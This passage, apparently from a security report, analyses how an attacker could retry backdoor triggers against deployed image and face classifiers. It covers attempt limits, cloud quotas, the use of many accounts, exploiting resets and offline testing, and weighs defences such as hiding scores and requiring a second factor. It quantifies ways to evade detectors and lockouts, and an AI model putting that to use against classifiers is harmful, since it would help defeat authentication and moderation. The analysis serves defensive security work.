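At a pass rate of 1%, the attacker can expect 99 flagged queries before one is accepted. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the base cost is about 0.1% of the total. Under Meta's rules, 99 violations would use up about 14 accounts. At a pass rate of 20%, the attacker can expect four flagged queries and would probably need only one account.

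Whether a failed attempt is flagged depends partly on the service. The system flags any attempt that the detector rejects. At a door or an upload filter, it also flags an attempt if the trigger does nothing, because the classifier then gives the answer the attacker was trying to avoid. A service that only names the objects in a picture has no forbidden answers, so a trigger that does nothing costs the attacker only the base price of the query.

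Blind retries produce a higher share of flagged queries than any attack in the table, but they may produce fewer in total. With a pass rate above about 0.28%, the attacker would have at least even odds of succeeding before reaching the 244 flagged queries that ordinary RayS needed. The modified version needed 103 on the same classifier, so the attacker would need a pass rate of about 0.67% to have even odds of beating that number. Below these rates, an attacker might do just as well without a backdoor.

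The comparison is rough, because RayS was tested without a detector and any wrong answer from the classifier counted as success. An attacker who needs a specific answer, such as "Alice", has a harder task, so a backdoor could be worth having even at a lower pass rate.

Debenedetti and colleagues' method of approaching from the accepted side doesn't help with blind retries, because random triggers can't be ordered from safe to risky. An attacker could still avoid some violations by testing triggers on harmless pictures first. If an upload filter accepts a holiday photograph with a random square on it, its detector may also accept that square on a forbidden picture. If the detector rejects the photograph, a moderator who checks will find nothing forbidden in it. The test doesn't show whether the trigger activates the backdoor, since the filter should accept a holiday photograph anyway.

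### Attempt limits, quotas and prices

Systems that recognise faces or fingerprints often have strict limits on failed attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for US government agencies' online accounts, allow five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has presentation attack detection, a check for fakes such as masks or photographs. The guidelines require this check for face recognition, so compliant systems of that kind can allow ten.

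After an initial run of failed attempts, the biometric login system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the system checks for fakes, it must disable biometric login and offer another method if the user has one set up. At the minimum delay, an attacker could make 100 attempts on one account in about 45 minutes. Agencies may set lower limits.

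Face ID allows five unsuccessful matches before the device requires a passcode, according to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*.

Image-classification services in the cloud have much looser limits. Google Cloud lets each project send its Vision service 1,800 requests a minute by default. Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing*, the first 1,000 images a month are free, and label detection then costs $1.50 per 1,000 images, up to 5 million. The default limits in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* range from 5 to 100 image requests a second, depending on the region and operation. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $0.001 per image for the first million.

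| System | Five attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Face login under NIST's rules | Allowed without delay | About 100 rounds of 100 failures, with a reset between rounds |
| Apple's Face ID | Allowed, but then requires the passcode | About 2,000 rounds of five, with the passcode between rounds |
| Google Cloud's Vision service | Less than a second, free | 5.6 minutes, $13.50 |
| AWS's Rekognition service | A second or less, half a cent | Between 100 seconds and 33 minutes, $10 |

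The prices for 10,000 images assume that the customer has used no other images that month and, for Rekognition, has no free allowance left.

Unlike the biometric limits, which count failures, the cloud quotas count all requests. Google Cloud describes its quotas as a way to ensure fairness and reduce spikes in demand, and customers can ask for higher ones. The price would not deter a serious attacker either. The longest search that Zhu and colleagues' settings allowed, 10 million queries, would take just under four days at Google Cloud's default rate and cost about $12,500. Neither service is known to have a backdoor, but their terms show that a paid classification service may do little to limit repeated queries.

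Biometric limits are much stricter, but their designers assumed less capable attackers. NIST illustrates its general limit of 100 failed logins with an attacker guessing a six-digit code, who would succeed within 100 guesses about 0.01% of the time. A face-recognition system that meets NIST's accuracy requirement wrongly accepts at most one random stranger in 10,000, so 100 independent attempts would succeed at most about 1% of the time. A backdoor with a pass rate of 1% would succeed within 100 attempts 63% of the time.

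Apple says the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID is less than one in a million, so the chance of unlocking it within five independent attempts would be less than one in 200,000. If the recognition model had a backdoor that worked on 20% of attempts, an attacker would unlock the phone within five independent attempts about two times in three.

NIST's higher limit on face recognition attempts may also be too lenient for backdoor attacks. NIST doubles the limit because the check for fakes should stop many impostors. But an attacker wearing sunglasses that act as a trigger is a real person in front of the camera, so a check that looks for masks and photographs might not detect them.

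### Many accounts

Whether extra accounts help an attacker depends on which account the failures count against. Failed attempts to log in as Alice count against Alice's account, so the attacker gains nothing by opening others. On a site that accepts uploads, failures count against the attacker's own account, and the attacker can switch to a new one. Debenedetti and colleagues note that people can buy Facebook accounts.

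A well-funded organisation can obtain many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three competing AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to extract Claude's abilities and improve their own models. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

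A backdoor attacker with 24,000 accounts and seven permitted failures on each could make 168,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had about a one in 242,000 chance of passing, the attacker would have even odds of getting at least one through. Most backdoor attackers would have far fewer accounts. Their accounts also might not last as long as those in Anthropic's case, where many of the requests looked harmless individually, whereas a service that bans users for forbidden uploads can act on each upload.

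Running many accounts also leaves evidence. Anthropic found identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It used IP addresses and other data to identify the organisations behind them, and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still in progress. An operator who links accounts can apply one limit to the whole group, though the attacker may already have made thousands of attempts.

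The system at the office door compares each visitor with every employee, so when it rejects a stranger who was trying to pass as Alice, it can't count the failure against her. The company could count consecutive failures at the door itself, but an attacker could then lock everyone out by failing on purpose. Requiring visitors to enter a name or present a card before the camera takes a picture would let the system count failures separately for each employee.

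### Resets and honest users

NIST recommends that a successful login reset the count of failures. A colleague who can sometimes use the device Alice logs in on could stop after 99 failures, wait for her to log in, and start again. With 99 attempts a day and a pass rate of 0.1%, the colleague would have an even chance of being accepted within a week. If the office door counts consecutive failures by anyone, the attacker only has to wait for the next employee to get in.

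An operator could instead limit the total number of failures in a month, consecutive or not. That would stop an attacker from exploiting resets, but it would also affect employees whom the camera often fails to recognise. NIST recommends that biometric systems wrongly reject their own users less than 5% of the time, and it notes that users can often succeed by trying again.

Suppose the door's camera wrongly rejects 5% of employees' attempts, and an input-level detector independently rejects 5% of clean pictures. An employee's attempt would then fail almost 10% of the time. If 1,000 people each use the door twice a day, about 19 visits a day would begin with two consecutive failures, so the company couldn't treat a second failure as an attack. Five consecutive failures would happen only about once every two months. In practice, they would probably happen more often, because errors are not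 independent and someone with a bandaged face, for example, may fail every time.

### Models that an attacker can buy or hold

Limits on live queries matter less if the attacker can test inputs elsewhere. For example, the provider of the commercial filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested expects customers to send it sexual images and does not penalise them for it. If a social media site used the same filter, an attacker could pay for access, search for a version of a picture that passes, and upload only that version. The site would then receive a single query, which it would accept. Paik and colleagues used a purchased face-comparison service in a similar way.

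An attacker may also have the device. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that label-only attacks suit an attacker with physical access to a protected model, such as a phone's face recognition or a self-driving system. An attacker using their own phone knows the passcode and can enter it after every five failures, so 10,000 attempts would be tedious but possible. The results would help against Alice's phone only if the backdoor worked regardless of who had enrolled, as Guo and colleagues' "master key" is meant to.

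NIST recommends comparing faces on the user's device where possible, because a central system could let attackers operate on a larger scale. But on-device comparison also gives anyone who buys the device a copy of the model to practise attacks on.

If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can limit how often an attacker queries a private copy. The attacker can also read the copy's confidence scores, even if the deployed service returns only labels. A malicious supplier has this access from the start.

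### Telling the attacker less

A service can make guided search harder by returning only a label, without the scores that Zhu and colleagues' search relied on. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that security-critical systems return confidence scores. But hiding the scores has little effect on blind redrawing, because the attacker only needs to know when an attempt has succeeded. Hiding them also doesn't rule out every guided attack, since RayS needs only labels.

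The operator can also return the same response whether the detector rejected the picture or the classifier labeled it "stranger". The attacker then can't tell whether to look for a less conspicuous trigger or a more effective one. The attacks that Feng, Fawaz and colleagues adapted to Blacklight relied on distinguishing rejections from ordinary classifier outputs, so hiding the difference should make them harder. But it also keeps an honest employee from learning that taking off sunglasses would solve the problem.

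Delaying each answer slows a search in which each step depends on the one before. If an upload service took an hour to respond, a search with 10,000 successive steps would take 417 days. A blind attacker doesn't need earlier answers to choose its next trigger, so it could submit 100 different triggers at once and read all the answers an hour later. Delays could help this attacker if the service checked all of an account's uploads before applying penalties. To prevent this, the service would have to stop checking an account's uploads once the account reached the violation limit. A classifier at a door could delay its answer only briefly, because honest users wouldn't tolerate a long wait.

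Requiring a second means of identification offers stronger protection. NIST permits biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key. Even a trigger that always works would get the attacker past only the biometric check, and trying more triggers would not help with the other. The attacker would also have to steal or borrow Alice's device.

When a system compares faces centrally, NIST also requires it to authenticate the camera, or the device the camera belongs to, before capturing a picture. This should make it harder to submit a prepared image file in place of a live photograph. Many of the triggers described earlier depend on precise changes to individual pixels and would be difficult to use under this rule, but makeup, hats and glasses would still work.

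### How attackers behave in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and academia, titled a 2022 paper "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". A gradient shows how to adjust each part of an input to change a model's answer, and calculating it normally requires the model's weights. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

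Work on intrusion detection, where a classifier looks for malicious network traffic, reaches a similar conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes to the traffic that require no queries or knowledge of the model. It adds that these systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a hypothetical attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best ones.

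Attackers may also avoid the classifier altogether. *PhishLumos* (2025), which describes a system for detecting phishing campaigns, found that automated scanners could not retrieve the content of 77% of the phishing addresses it studied, because of access errors and cloaking, in which a site shows scanners different content from what victims see. The share rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024. Some of the errors may have been accidental, but cloaking lets a phisher hide the page from a detector instead of finding a version that the detector will accept.

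Apruzzese and colleagues' observation about gradients doesn't count against blind trigger retries, which need no gradients and are about as simple as an attack can be once the backdoor is in place. Planting the backdoor is the difficult part, and the observation is little help in estimating how often anyone does that.

None of the works discussed here, including the three poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, documents an attacker retrying backdoor triggers against a live service. The absence of reports is weak evidence that this has never happened, since platforms publish little about their filters and an operator unaware of the backdoor might record a successful trigger as an ordinary accepted query.
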